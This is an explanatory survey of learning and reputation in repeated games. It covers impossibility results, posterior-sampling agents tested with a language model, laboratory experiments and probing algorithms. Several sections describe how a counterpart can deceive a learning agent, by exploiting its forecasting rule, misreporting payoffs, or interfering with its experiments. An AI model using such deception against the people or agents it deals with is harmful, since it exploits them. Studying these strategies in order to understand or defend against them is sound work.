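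For almost all payoffs, then, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles near an equilibrium. This holds for any discount factors below 1 and any learning rule based on observed actions, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. The average squared forecasting error does not approach zero, so the errors are also frequent.

The theorem covers games similar to matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires randomising. Foster and Young prove a weaker result for other games. If normally distributed amounts are added once, at the start, to the payoffs of any finite game, failure has a positive probability, because the altered game may be similar to matching pennies.

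If each player in matching pennies plays a best response to how often the other has chosen each side in the past, a rule called *fictitious play*, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. An outside observer could learn how often B plays heads over a year by counting, although A still could not predict what B intends to play tomorrow.

Correct beliefs about the population of types do not solve the problem either. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the entrants' beliefs are right on average across all the incumbents they might face. Foster and Young find that even when players' beliefs are right in this sense, their forecasts are far from correct for almost every individual opponent. For example, a forecast of 50% heads may describe the population well even if half its members are certain to play heads and the other half tails.

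One way round the argument is to make the players exactly indifferent between their options. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does this by giving both players a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle can influence the players' calculations enough to make heads and tails equal in value, so they can randomise. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains a grain of truth, and shows that play in repeated games then leads to Nash equilibria. However, the players must share the same oracle, which is a strong assumption for agents built separately by different people.

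### Learning only what optimal play produces

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, narrows the impossibility result by asking whether players need to be able to learn about an evil twin. His example is a coordination game. Both players earn 2 if the first plays heads and the second plays tails, both earn 1 if they do the reverse, and both earn 0 if their choices match. If the first player always plays heads, its evil twin also always plays heads, and both earn 0 forever. The twin could earn 2 by switching to tails, so it harms itself as much as its opponent.

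If both players optimise and predict correctly, this never happens. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the play that their own optimal strategies would generate. To cause trouble under this weaker condition, the twin would have to be what he calls an *evil genius*, which hurts its opponent while doing the best it can for itself.

Norman separates the two kinds of game by comparing payoffs a player can secure. The table lists these payoffs for the first player in each game. In matching pennies, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

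| | Matching pennies | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to (*minmax*) | 0 | 2/3 |
| Best result from announcing one action, if the opponent then does its worst | −1 | 0 |
| Best result from announcing one action, if the opponent then does what is best for itself | −1 | 2 |

Nachbar's impossibility result applies to both games because the second row is below the first. Norman's version applies only if the third row is below the first for every player, which is true of matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors but not of coordination games. Even when this condition holds, the result covers only sufficiently impatient players, but Norman also proves that the conflict persists at any discount factor if nearly optimal play always involves randomising over every action.

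Outside these cases, if players have nearly optimal strategies and can learn the resulting play, they eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Norman shows that this can happen in a coordination game even when players start with crude beliefs, such as a uniform prior over all opponent strategies that depend on at most a known number of past rounds. The players must know this limit because, without it, strategies that have looked almost identical so far could still differ in new ways forever.

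The result therefore gives a prober some reason for optimism when both sides gain from being predictable. It shows that suitable beliefs and strategies exist, but the prober would still have to know that its counterpart was using them.

### Agents that sample from their beliefs

The theorems above assume that players choose the best action, or nearly the best, given everything they believe. Kang argues that language models instead sample their choices, and that their behaviour is closer to picking one hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability and acting as if it were true. Kang calls the formal version of this *posterior-sampling best response*.

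Such an agent sometimes responds to the wrong hypothesis, but the expected cost has a simple limit. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the posterior probabilities are p1, p2 and so on, the agent loses at most

1 − (p1² + p2² + …)

compared with the best response to all its beliefs together. With posteriors of 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.18. With 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02, so the cost of sampling becomes negligible once the agent is nearly certain.

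Kang proves that if all players behave this way in an infinitely repeated game with visible actions, play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The stage game is outside Norman's troublesome class, so at least one player can secure its minmax payoff by announcing a single action to opponents who then do what is best for themselves. This excludes matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors.
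- Each player's prior satisfies the absolute-continuity form of the grain of truth.
- Each player chooses from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true strategy. The posterior must eventually concentrate on strategies that are equivalent to the true one, in the sense that every plan the player could follow from then on would earn the same against them.

The last assumption is strict enough to fail in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation there leaves both grim trigger and unconditional cooperation on the list, but the two are not equivalent, because a plan to defect would earn very different amounts against them.

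Kang also analyses agents that only predict the opponent's next action and respond to it. Under similar assumptions, these agents converge to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent must also consider how its current action will affect later rounds.

In simulations, Kang had copies of a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play each other in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. The model played without special instructions, with the one-step procedure, or with posterior sampling. The results agreed with the theory, which predicts that one-step agents can reach an equilibrium of the stage game but generally cannot sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards, while posterior-sampling agents can.

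However, the results depended largely on the posterior-sampling procedure. The model named one opponent strategy from a fixed list, and the procedure then simulated several replies to that strategy and chose the one that earned the most. Kang designed the list so that observed play would rule out the wrong candidates, and left out strategies that would have cooperated and punished in the same way as the intended one. The simulations therefore support the theory in cases where its assumptions hold. A prober that meets an unfamiliar agent cannot ensure that its list includes the agent's strategy.

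### The deception bonus

A counterpart may also benefit from a learner's false predictions. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the counterpart can gain when the learner's choices depend only on how often the counterpart has played each action. The paper concentrates on a learner that picks the action that would have earned it the most against all of the counterpart's past actions. This rule is optimal if the counterpart's next action is drawn from the same frequencies as its earlier ones, so the learner in effect assumes stationarity.

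Ahmadi and colleagues compare the counterpart's gains with what it could earn honestly, by announcing a fixed strategy and keeping to it while the learner best responds. Economists call the highest payoff available this way the *Stackelberg value*. The fixed strategy may be random, so choosing actions by tossing a coin does not count as deception. The *deception bonus* is how much more the counterpart can earn over the whole game by choosing its sequence of actions freely.

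One of their examples is a variant of matching pennies in which the learner can also pass. The counterpart's payoff comes first:

| | Learner plays heads | Learner plays tails | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart plays heads | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, just above 0 |
| Counterpart plays tails | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, just above 0 |

If the counterpart announces that it will play one side of the coin more often than the other, the learner plays that side and the counterpart loses on average. The counterpart's best announcement is a fair coin. The learner responds by passing, so the benchmark is zero.

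Now suppose the counterpart alternates, starting with tails. The learner begins with heads because all its options are tied.

| Round | Counterpart's past actions | Learner | Counterpart | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Heads | Tails | 1 |
| 2 | 1 tails | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 tails, 1 heads | Pass | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 2 tails, 1 heads | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 tails, 2 heads | Pass | Tails | 0 |
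| 6 | 3 tails, 2 heads | Tails | Heads | 1 |

The last two rows repeat indefinitely. Whenever the counts are equal, the learner passes, and the counterpart plays tails without losing any points. This puts tails one ahead, so the learner bets on tails and loses. Over 100 rounds the counterpart earns 51 points, or about half a point per round, and the learner loses almost the same amount. The learner could have avoided any loss by always passing.

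The counterpart can gain no bonus in games where the learner has an action that is always best, because the learner's predictions don't affect its choice. In one such game, the learner earns 1 from its first action and 0 from its second, whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart would receive 10 if it played its own first action while the learner played its second. But nothing the learner observes makes its second action attractive, so the counterpart can do no better than the 1 per round it could earn honestly.

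Ahmadi and colleagues also generated random games and calculated the bonus against the same learner. When the players' interests were directly opposed, the average bonus was substantial and increased with the number of actions. When the players' payoffs were independent, the bonus was consistently low, perhaps because such games more often contain outcomes that suit both. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner did not become harder to deceive as it gathered data.

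### How hard it is to deceive a learner

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best deceptive sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This remains true if the counterpart only seeks any fixed fraction of the best payoff, and even if the players' interests are directly opposed. In one of their games, the counterpart has only five actions but must play four of them in exactly the right proportions for 12,900 rounds before the learner makes the mistake that benefits the counterpart.

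This should not reassure a learner much, because the difficulty arises as the number of actions grows. For small games, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that computes the best total for every possible combination of action counts. With two actions for the counterpart, three for the learner and 100 rounds, it needs on the order of 100,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

A counterpart that does not know the learner's rule can sometimes identify it by probing, treating the rule as the learner's type. Suppose the counterpart has a list of possible rules, all deterministic and based only on the last m rounds. It can play m actions for which two of the rules prescribe different responses, then discard any rule inconsistent with the response it sees. With ten candidate rules and a memory of five rounds, this takes on the order of 50 rounds.

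If the rules may randomise, one response does not settle which rule the learner uses. In Ahmadi and colleagues' method for this case, the counterpart prepares one sequence of actions for each candidate rule. The first m actions fill the learner's memory and the next m exploit it. The counterpart tries the sequences and gradually favours those that earn more, treating the choice as a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown average payoffs. In the long run it earns at least about half of what it could have earned had it known the rule. The method requires an action that gives both players a payoff of zero, which the counterpart can repeat to clear the learner's memory between attempts.

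### Followers that misrepresent their payoffs

Deception can also affect a prober that wants to learn its counterpart's payoffs before committing to a strategy. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Ahmadi and colleagues cite studies in which the follower misreports its type, or acts as if its payoffs were different, so that the leader chooses a strategy the follower prefers. Later studies examine how a follower can best deceive a leader that learns from its responses.

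For example, suppose a leader chooses between X and Y. After X, the follower's best reply gives the leader 3 and the follower 1, while another reply gives both 0. Y gives the leader 2 and the follower 3. A leader that knew the follower's payoffs would choose X. But if the follower always answers X with the reply that gives both 0, the leader may conclude that the follower prefers that reply and switch to Y. The follower loses 1 each time the leader tries X and gains 2 in each round after the switch. Similarly, a weak incumbent in the chain-store game accepts a loss from fighting an early entrant in order to deter later ones.

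How much a counterpart can gain by deceiving a learner depends on how the learner learns. A *no-regret* learner eventually does at least as well, on average, as it would have done by always playing its best single action. This gives its payoff some protection but doesn't always prevent deception. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, earlier work found that a counterpart can earn more than the Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing openly to a strategy, against a common kind of no-regret learner that rarely uses actions that would have done clearly worse in the past. Another study identified the learning rules that hold the counterpart to the Stackelberg value. Under those rules, the counterpart can still benefit from committing openly, but it gains nothing more by misleading the learner.

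### When the counterpart controls the signal

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) shows that using better measurements to overcome deception can backfire. In its model, an investor receives noisy reports on a startup's performance and can withdraw when an opportunity arises. A good startup performs well without special effort, while a bad one can secretly pay to produce equally good results.

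If the reports become very precise, a bad startup that did not inflate its results would soon be exposed, so it inflates them almost all the time. The investor then learns little from them about the startup's type. When the investor has frequent opportunities to withdraw, its payoff falls towards what it would have earned with no reports, and it would do better with moderately noisy reports. When those opportunities are rare, a bad startup has less reason to inflate its results, and more precise reports help the investor.

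A bad startup inflates its results most when its reputation is at the point where the investor would withdraw. Expected performance can therefore improve just before the funding ends, and a prober that treated the improvement as evidence of a good startup would become more confident at the wrong time. As both sides become extremely patient, the investor learns nothing useful, another instance of the ratchet effect.

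Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, study a counterpart that interferes directly with the learner's experiments. To find the action that minimizes its own loss, the learner changes its action slightly in a random direction each round, observes the resulting loss and uses it to estimate which way to move. The counterpart receives a leaked signal about the random change before it chooses its own action.

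Suppose that increasing the learner's action by 1 would raise its cost by 2, while the same increase in the counterpart's action would lower the learner's cost by 3. The learner tries an increase of 0.1, which by itself would raise its cost by 0.2. But if the counterpart also increases its action by 0.1, that lowers the learner's cost by 0.3, and the net change is −0.1. The learner measures this change correctly but attributes all of it to its own action, so it concludes that it should increase its action, although doing so by itself raises its cost.

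Averaging over more rounds does not help, because the counterpart's changes always accompany the learner's. Nor do smaller experiments, because the counterpart can shrink its changes in proportion. Tang and colleagues prove that the two players converge to the neighbourhood of a different steady state, which they call a *deceptive Nash equilibrium*. The proof covers a class of two-player games with a single ordinary equilibrium and requires the interference to be weak enough for learning to remain stable. In some of these games, the shift lowers the counterpart's cost.

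Even an unreliable leak causes error. If the counterpart intercepts the signal in only 30% of rounds, the error in the learner's estimate is 30% as large as it would be if every signal were intercepted. To break the correlation, a prober that experiments at random has to keep each probe secret until the counterpart has acted, for example by disguising the random changes or altering the timing so that the counterpart cannot respond within the same round.

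### The step that fails

In the matching-pennies variant with a pass, suppose a prober considers two types of counterpart, one that plays heads or tails with equal probability and one that plays tails 90% of the time. If the counterpart actually alternates between tails and heads, each pair of moves multiplies the odds on the first type by 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or about 2.8. Starting from even odds, after 20 rounds the prober wrongly puts the odds that the counterpart is tossing a fair coin at about 27,000 to 1.

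The prober is right that the counterpart plays heads half the time overall, but it wrongly assumes that the counterpart is stationary, so its likelihoods ignore the history. Whenever tails is one ahead, the prober is about to bet on tails, and the counterpart plays heads with probability 1.

The prober could correct this by sorting past rounds according to its own prediction. In the rounds where it was about to bet on tails, it would find that the counterpart always played heads, and it would start betting on heads instead. That works as long as the counterpart keeps alternating. But a counterpart that also optimises would respond to the prober's new rule, and likelihoods from the earlier rounds would no longer apply. If both are fully rational and neither knows the other's exact payoffs, Foster and Young's theorem implies that no finer sorting of past rounds can make both sides' forecasts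 accurate in a game like this.

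## Laboratory experiments with people

In Foster and Young's example, neither player knows how much the other values an ice cream cone. An experimenter can remove much of this uncertainty by paying people according to a known table, telling everyone how common each type is, and announcing the last round. Camerer and Weigelt (1988) did this in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, using a lending game that closely resembles the chain-store game.

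One borrower meets eight lenders, one in each round. Each lender sees everything that has happened so far and decides whether to lend. If it lends, the borrower either repays or defaults. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalysed the data and gives these payoffs, in an experimental currency, for the sessions with the most honest borrowers:

| Outcome | Lender | Normal borrower | Honest borrower |
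|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan not repaid | −100 | 150 | 0 |

The honest borrower corresponds to Kreps and Wilson's strong incumbent. The normal borrower would default if there were only one loan, but may repay for a while to attract more. Camerer and Weigelt made 33% of borrowers honest in three sessions, 10% in another three and none in the last two. Each session repeated the eight-round game roughly 70 to 100 times.

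A lender breaks even if the chance of repayment is 11/14, or 79%. Solving the game with 33% honest borrowers gives the following predictions:

| Round | Probability that the borrower is honest, if it has repaid every round | Share of games with a loan in this round | Chance that a normal borrower defaults on the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 38% | 56% | 35% |
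| 6 | 49% | 28% | 42% |
| 7 | 62% | 14% | 56% |
| 8 | 79% | 7% | 100% |

### Imitation that lasts too long

Normal borrowers imitated honest ones until near the end. *Behavioural Game Theory*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, reports that these borrowers rarely defaulted in early rounds but usually did so in rounds 7 and 8 if they still received a loan. Lenders learned to lend in the early rounds and rarely lent in the last two. Both patterns became sharper as a session went on.

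However, borrowers kept up the imitation longer than the equilibrium predicts and defaulted less often. In every version of the experiment, default rates rose almost every round, as predicted, but from too low a level. Lenders also made some loans to borrowers who had already defaulted, which they never do in the equilibrium because a default proves that the borrower is normal.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that defaults came late because lenders distrusted the experimenters' figures. A lender might think that some borrowers would repay even though the payoff table rewards them for defaulting. Camerer and Weigelt called the probability of this a *homemade prior*, because lenders brought it with them. If lenders start out more trusting, borrowers can wait longer before defaulting. With a homemade prior of 17%, the total probability of an honest borrower in the 33% sessions becomes 0.33 +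 0.17 × 0.67, or 44%, and the first defaults move from round 4 to round 5.

To estimate the homemade prior, Camerer and Weigelt found the first round with a substantial number of defaults and calculated which prior would make borrowers start defaulting at that rate in that round. The estimate was close to 17% in both the 33% and the 10% sessions. They then ran the two sessions that had no honest borrowers, in which lenders had never heard of such a type, and again got about 17%.

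This agreement is impressive, but each estimate uses only one round of the data. Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior from all the rounds, leaving out the first third of each session, when people were still learning the game. The estimates were 20% with no honest borrowers, 19% with 10% honest borrowers, and 7% with 33% honest borrowers. Estimates for individual sessions ranged from 7% to 55%.

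Some such prior is clearly necessary. In the sessions with no honest borrowers, the equilibrium without such a prior predicts no lending, and Schmidt found that it fit the data worse than a model in which every decision was a coin toss. But a prior that varies this much from group to group is of little use to a prober that must choose one before meeting its counterpart.

### Reducing the temptation to default

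A stricter test is to change the payoffs and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the equilibrium, a normal borrower randomises only if defaulting and repaying are equally good. Defaulting earns it 90 more than repaying in the current round, and a loan in the next round is worth 140 more than no loan, so the next lender must lend with probability 90/140, or 64%. If the payoff from defaulting were only 100, these amounts would fall to 40 and 90, and the next lender would lend with probability 44%. The borrower's default rates would stay the same, because they depend only on the lender's payoffs.

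The theory therefore predicts that lenders will lend less often when borrowers have less to gain from default. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested this in a six-round version of the game. With the original payoffs, their results resembled Camerer and Weigelt's. When they reduced the normal borrower's payoff from default, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. According to Schmidt, the borrowers' strategies also changed, although under the theory they should not have. People may have reasoned that a borrower with less to gain from default is less likely to default.

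A homemade prior cannot explain this result. It would change when the defaults begin, but it should not depend on how much a normal borrower earns by defaulting. Yet Schmidt's estimate of the prior rose from 6% with the original payoffs to 30% with the new ones, which suggests that the estimate was making up for some other failure of the model.

Besides changing the number of rounds, Neral and Ochs kept a single lender for all six rounds and had the experimenters repay the loans of honest borrowers. These changes make it hard to compare their experiment with the earlier one, but do not affect the comparison between their own two sets of payoffs.

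The failure matters to a prober that wants to calculate likelihoods from payoffs instead of observing them. Near the end of the game, the equilibrium likelihoods depend on borrowers defaulting exactly often enough to keep lenders indifferent. The people in these experiments imitated for strategic reasons but did not default at that rate, so a prober that knew all the payoffs would still have misjudged how strongly a repayment indicated the borrower's type.

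### Weak incumbents in the laboratory

Early attempts to produce predatory pricing in experimental markets had mixed results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe one study that found none even under very favourable conditions and another that did find it, though later researchers could reproduce that result only with a simpler design. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, used the more abstract chain-store game, in which one incumbent faced a different entrant in each of eight rounds.

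Weak incumbents often fought every entrant in the early rounds, whether or not the experimenters had made some incumbents strong. Schmidt reports that the data from games without strong incumbents gave no support to Selten's backward induction. People therefore imitated a tough type that the experimenters had not put into the game.

This supports Kreps and Wilson's account of why reputations form. But Jung and colleagues rejected several of the model's specific predictions and found important departures from more general versions of it. Adding a homemade prior did not explain these departures.

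### Whether observers see through the imitation

Lenders seldom lent in rounds 7 and 8, even to borrowers who had never defaulted, as though they discounted a good record near the end. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) covers 28 sessions of eight-round lending and entry games, with about 25,000 observations. When the experimenters measured players' beliefs directly, the beliefs were extremely accurate and showed none of the overconfidence common in psychological studies. But they were only weakly correlated with the beliefs that the paper's models attributed to the players.

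Observers can therefore make good forecasts without updating the probabilities of types as the theory describes. Camerer, Ho and Chong propose a model in which lenders learn from how lending has turned out, both in earlier rounds of the current game and in the same round of previous games, without thinking about types at all. A lender can learn that round 7 is dangerous, for example, because borrowers defaulted in that round of previous games. By the model's estimate, 89% of borrowers foresee how lenders will learn and choose their actions to influence it, which Camerer, Ho and Chong call *strategic teaching*.

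They fitted the model to 70% of Camerer and Weigelt's games and tested it on the rest, where it predicted 75.8% of choices correctly. A version of the equilibrium model that allows for mistakes predicted 72.3%. The gap is modest, but the equilibrium model could fit the data only by assuming that players expected 91% of normal borrowers to act as if they were honest. It therefore missed the sharp rise in defaults in rounds 7 and 8. A prober would make the same error if it concluded from the long run of repayments that the borrower liked to repay.

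Schmidt also tested a stationary model, in which lenders, normal borrowers and honest borrowers each lent or repaid with a fixed probability, regardless of what had happened before. This model had three free parameters, more than the simpler reputation models, but it fitted much worse than any reputation model that included a homemade prior.

The loans that followed a default suggest a different kind of discounting, in which lenders may have treated the default as a mistake. Schmidt worked out an equilibrium in which everyone knows that players sometimes take an action they didn't intend. With an error rate fitted to the 33% sessions and a starting probability of 44% that the borrower is honest, a default in the first round lowers this probability to about 26% instead of zero, and the next lender still intends to lend 29% of the time. Allowing for errors is a sensible way to treat a noisy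 counterpart, but it fit the data poorly. At the 5% significance level, Schmidt rejected the version with both errors and extra honest borrowers in 11 of 15 sessions, compared with 4 of 15 for the ordinary equilibrium with a homemade prior.

### Observers who come back

In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, one repeated entrant has no more reason to probe than a series of entrants. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* tested this with a chain-store game and a game between buyers and sellers. Observers who stayed for the whole game challenged their counterparts significantly more often than those who played one round.

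The study attributes this to counterparts' past behaviour predicting their future behaviour better than the equilibrium requires, so an observer who stayed could profit from what they had learned.

The earlier chain-store example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose four stages remain, b is 1/2 and one incumbent in ten is strong. Half of the weak incumbents always give in, and the other half fight until the last stage and give in there, rather than randomising at each stage. An entrant at stage 4 then faces a fight with probability 0.55 and loses 0.05 on average, so an entrant with only one chance stays out. A repeated entrant should enter, because the incumbent gives in with probability 0.45, and the entrant then earns another 1.5 over the three later stages. If the incumbent fights, the entrant can wait until the last stage and expect 0.32 there. This plan is worth about 0.80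 in total, compared with 0.40 for staying out until the last stage.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In most experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, everyone has the same payoffs, so any unusual types are ones that participants bring with them. Participants cooperate more in early rounds than in late ones, as Kreps and colleagues' theory of imitated tit-for-tat suggests. But Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared repeated games with one-shot games and found that neither altruism nor reputation could explain how often people cooperated in the repeated ones. Altruism could explain cooperation in the one-shot games, where nobody has a reputation to protect. Only about a quarter of participants played in a way consistent with reputation building.

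Cooper and colleagues also mention an experiment by Kahn and Murnighan, who controlled the players' uncertainty about each other's payoffs. People still cooperated more than the theory predicted, much as borrowers in the lending game repaid more than predicted. In both cases, some people may simply have preferred to cooperate.

Chakraborty (2023) tried to separate these motives and classified between 6% and 20% of participants as altruists, with others cooperating to maintain a reputation. If both groups cooperate early, a prober cannot tell them apart by that behavior. If only 6% are altruists, a prober that assumed every early cooperator was an altruist would be wrong about most of them.

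### Assigned types and announced endings

An experimenter who assigns the types can recognise imitation. If a borrower who earns more from defaulting repays, the borrower is either imitating another type or has a preference that the payoff table does not capture. Outside the laboratory, the same repayment might also come from a borrower with different payoffs. An experimenter who also states how common the types are can calculate what a lender should believe after each repayment.

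A known last round makes the theory's predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) shows that the theory puts few limits on behaviour when there is no known last round. In the earlier example of a firm that chooses its effort, the paper's theorem implies that a very patient normal firm could make high effort anywhere from about a third of the time to all of the time. At the lower limit, customers buy the custom product in two thirds of the rounds, and the firm makes high effort in half of those. The firm earns an average of 2.5 in the rounds when customers buy the custom product and 1 in the rest, or 2 overall, which is what it would earn from constant high effort. An experimenter who saw high effort 40% of the time could therefore reject a particular equilibrium but not the theory.

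These designs cannot show how well people would infer a counterpart's type when nobody has told them what types exist. In the sessions with honest borrowers, the lenders knew both types and their frequencies. The researchers still had to assume that some other borrowers repaid against their assigned interests to explain the behaviour they observed, and they estimated the share of such borrowers afterwards from that same behaviour.

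The lenders also had far more experience than most probers will have. By the later games of a session, they had watched dozens of borrowers reach the final rounds and could learn when repayment stopped being a reliable sign. A prober that meets an unfamiliar agent once, and doesn't know when the relationship will end, has no earlier games to learn from.

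## Computer experiments with probing algorithms

People in the lending experiments learned over dozens of games when a counterpart's good record stopped being reliable. A computer program can instead calculate, before it acts, whether it should expect to gain more from a probe than it loses. To do this, it needs a list of rules the counterpart might be following and a probability for each.

### Valuing a probe

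Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation in a general form. In a repeated game with known payoffs, it reduces to

Q(a, b) = Σ P(o | b) × [r(a, o) + γV(b′)], summed over the counterpart's possible actions o.

Here b is the prober's current belief, which consists of the probability of each rule and any recent play the rules depend on. The prober's immediate payoff is r(a, o), γ is its discount factor, and b′ is its belief after the round. V(b) is the highest Q(a, b) over all actions. The value of an action, Q(a, b), is its expected immediate payoff plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible on what the prober will know next. A revealing action already raises V(b′), so the formula has no separate bonus for exploring.

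To see how much of an action's value comes from learning, let d be a plan for the later rounds and U(d) its payoff. Then

value of information = Σ P(o) × max E[U(d) | o] − max E[U(d)],

where each maximum is over the available plans. The first term lets the prober choose its plan after seeing the response, and the second makes it choose beforehand.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the counterpart is an unconditional cooperator with probability 10% and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating forever is worth 30. The prober could instead defect once, then cooperate in the next round while it watches the response. If it kept cooperating whatever the response, its expected total would be 29.57, which is 0.43 less than cooperating forever. If it can use the response, it will defect from the third round on against an unconditional cooperator,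 which makes the remaining rounds worth 50 instead of 30. The information is worth 0.1 × 20 × 0.81 = 1.62, so the test gains 1.19 on average.

Exact calculation is rarely feasible in larger problems, because every possible response leads to a new belief that needs its own plan. One of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's shortcuts looks one round ahead and then treats beliefs as fixed. Another estimates how much the prober would gain by learning an action's true long-run value, and adds that gain to the action's expected value. Suppose the best-looking action is worth 20, and an alternative has a 1/4 chance of being worth 30 and a 3/4 chance of being worth 14, averaging 18. Learning that the alternative is worth 30 would improve the prober's payoff by 10, while learning that it is worth 14 would change nothing. The average gain is therefore 2.5, which raises the alternative's score to 20.5, so the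 prober tries it. This shortcut overvalues weak evidence because it assumes that a single try reveals the true value.

### Inferring a small machine

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, assumed that the counterpart's rule was a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Their algorithm infers an automaton from the record of moves and replies, and their agent then computes the best strategy against it.

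An agent that always plays the best response to its current model can get stuck. Suppose the agent and a tit-for-tat player have been defecting against each other. A one-state machine that always defects fits the whole record, and the best response to that machine is to defect, so the agent never sees evidence that would correct its model. It could instead cooperate once, then return to defecting while it watches the reply. Against a counterpart that always defects, the agent loses 1 point by doing this. Against tit-for-tat, it learns that cooperation is possible, which raises the value of the game from 10 to about 26 at a discount factor of 0.9. The experiment is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 6%.

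In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) added exploration to their learner and tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Exploration significantly improved its results, and the learner outperformed both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement-learning agents, which adjust their behaviour according to past rewards without modelling the other player.

Exploring at random can do lasting damage, for instance by provoking a grim trigger player. *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally* (1998) therefore replaced the single inferred model with a probability distribution over several. The agent looks ahead and judges each action by its long-run effect on both its payoff and its knowledge of the counterpart. A journal article, *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999), followed.

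An automaton responds to an agent's moves by a fixed rule. Success against one shows that the agent can learn how its moves change the counterpart's behaviour, but not that it could follow a counterpart that revises its rule.

### Two learners with the same goal

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested their agents against counterparts that were also learning. In one of their games, both players receive the same payoff:

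| Payoff to each player | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays X | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent plays Y | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays Z | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty k is negative. The players do best by coordinating on one of the 10s, but they incur the penalty if they aim for different ones. They may settle for the 2, where neither can gain by changing its action alone. The payoffs varied randomly around these averages, and each player had to learn them as well as how the other player behaved. In each run, two copies of the same algorithm played each other.

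With k at −20 and a discount factor of 0.95, agents using the shortcut based on an action's true value reached a payoff of 10 in 25 of 30 runs. Agents that looked one round ahead reached it in 14 runs and settled for a payoff of 2 in the other 16. Three older methods, which steer the players towards the best outcome, reached it in almost every run but earned less in total because they incurred so many penalties first.

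When k was −100, the Bayesian agents with good prior information about the payoffs usually settled for the payoff of 2, yet they still earned much more than the other methods. A prober that discounts the future can therefore be right to stop exploring before it has found the best arrangement. But one of the two Bayesian versions earned less than WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learning algorithm, when the discount factor was 0.75 and the penalty was −20.

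Each Bayesian agent predicted its partner's next action from how often the partner had taken each action before. This assumes that the partner's strategy stays fixed, which is false when the partner is learning. The assumption did limited harm because both players wanted to coordinate, and the frequencies became accurate once their choices settled. A counterpart with opposed interests could exploit the same forecasting rule, as the alternating player did in the matching-pennies variant. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's general method would allow more realistic models of how a partner reacts, but they did not test any.

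### Recent play as the state

A counterpart that reacts to the prober can still be predictable if it bases its actions on only a limited number of past rounds. In *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, Chakraborty and Stone (2008) model such a counterpart as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a single agent in a changing environment, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The state is the last k rounds of play by both sides. The prober's action becomes part of the next state, so the model includes the counterpart's reactions.

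Chakraborty and Stone's learner records what the counterpart does after each recent history. For histories it has not yet tried, it assumes that the counterpart would do whatever suits the learner best. This assumption leads the learner to explore untried histories until it finds that the counterpart responds less favorably. One visit to a history is enough if the counterpart's rule is deterministic, but if the rule is random, the learner needs repeated visits to estimate the probabilities.

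The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 4 and its victim 1. One counterpart, called Godfather-lenient, cooperates if the learner has cooperated at least once in the last three rounds. After about 10 rounds, the learner had found the best reply, which is to defect twice, cooperate once and repeat. This earns an average of 3.67 per round.

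A stricter version cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row. The learner has to accept 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds before its counterpart cooperates, and it took about 55 rounds to discover that steady cooperation was best. It then earned 3 per round, the outcome the strict rule is designed to produce, so inferring a counterpart's rule correctly does not always let a prober exploit it.

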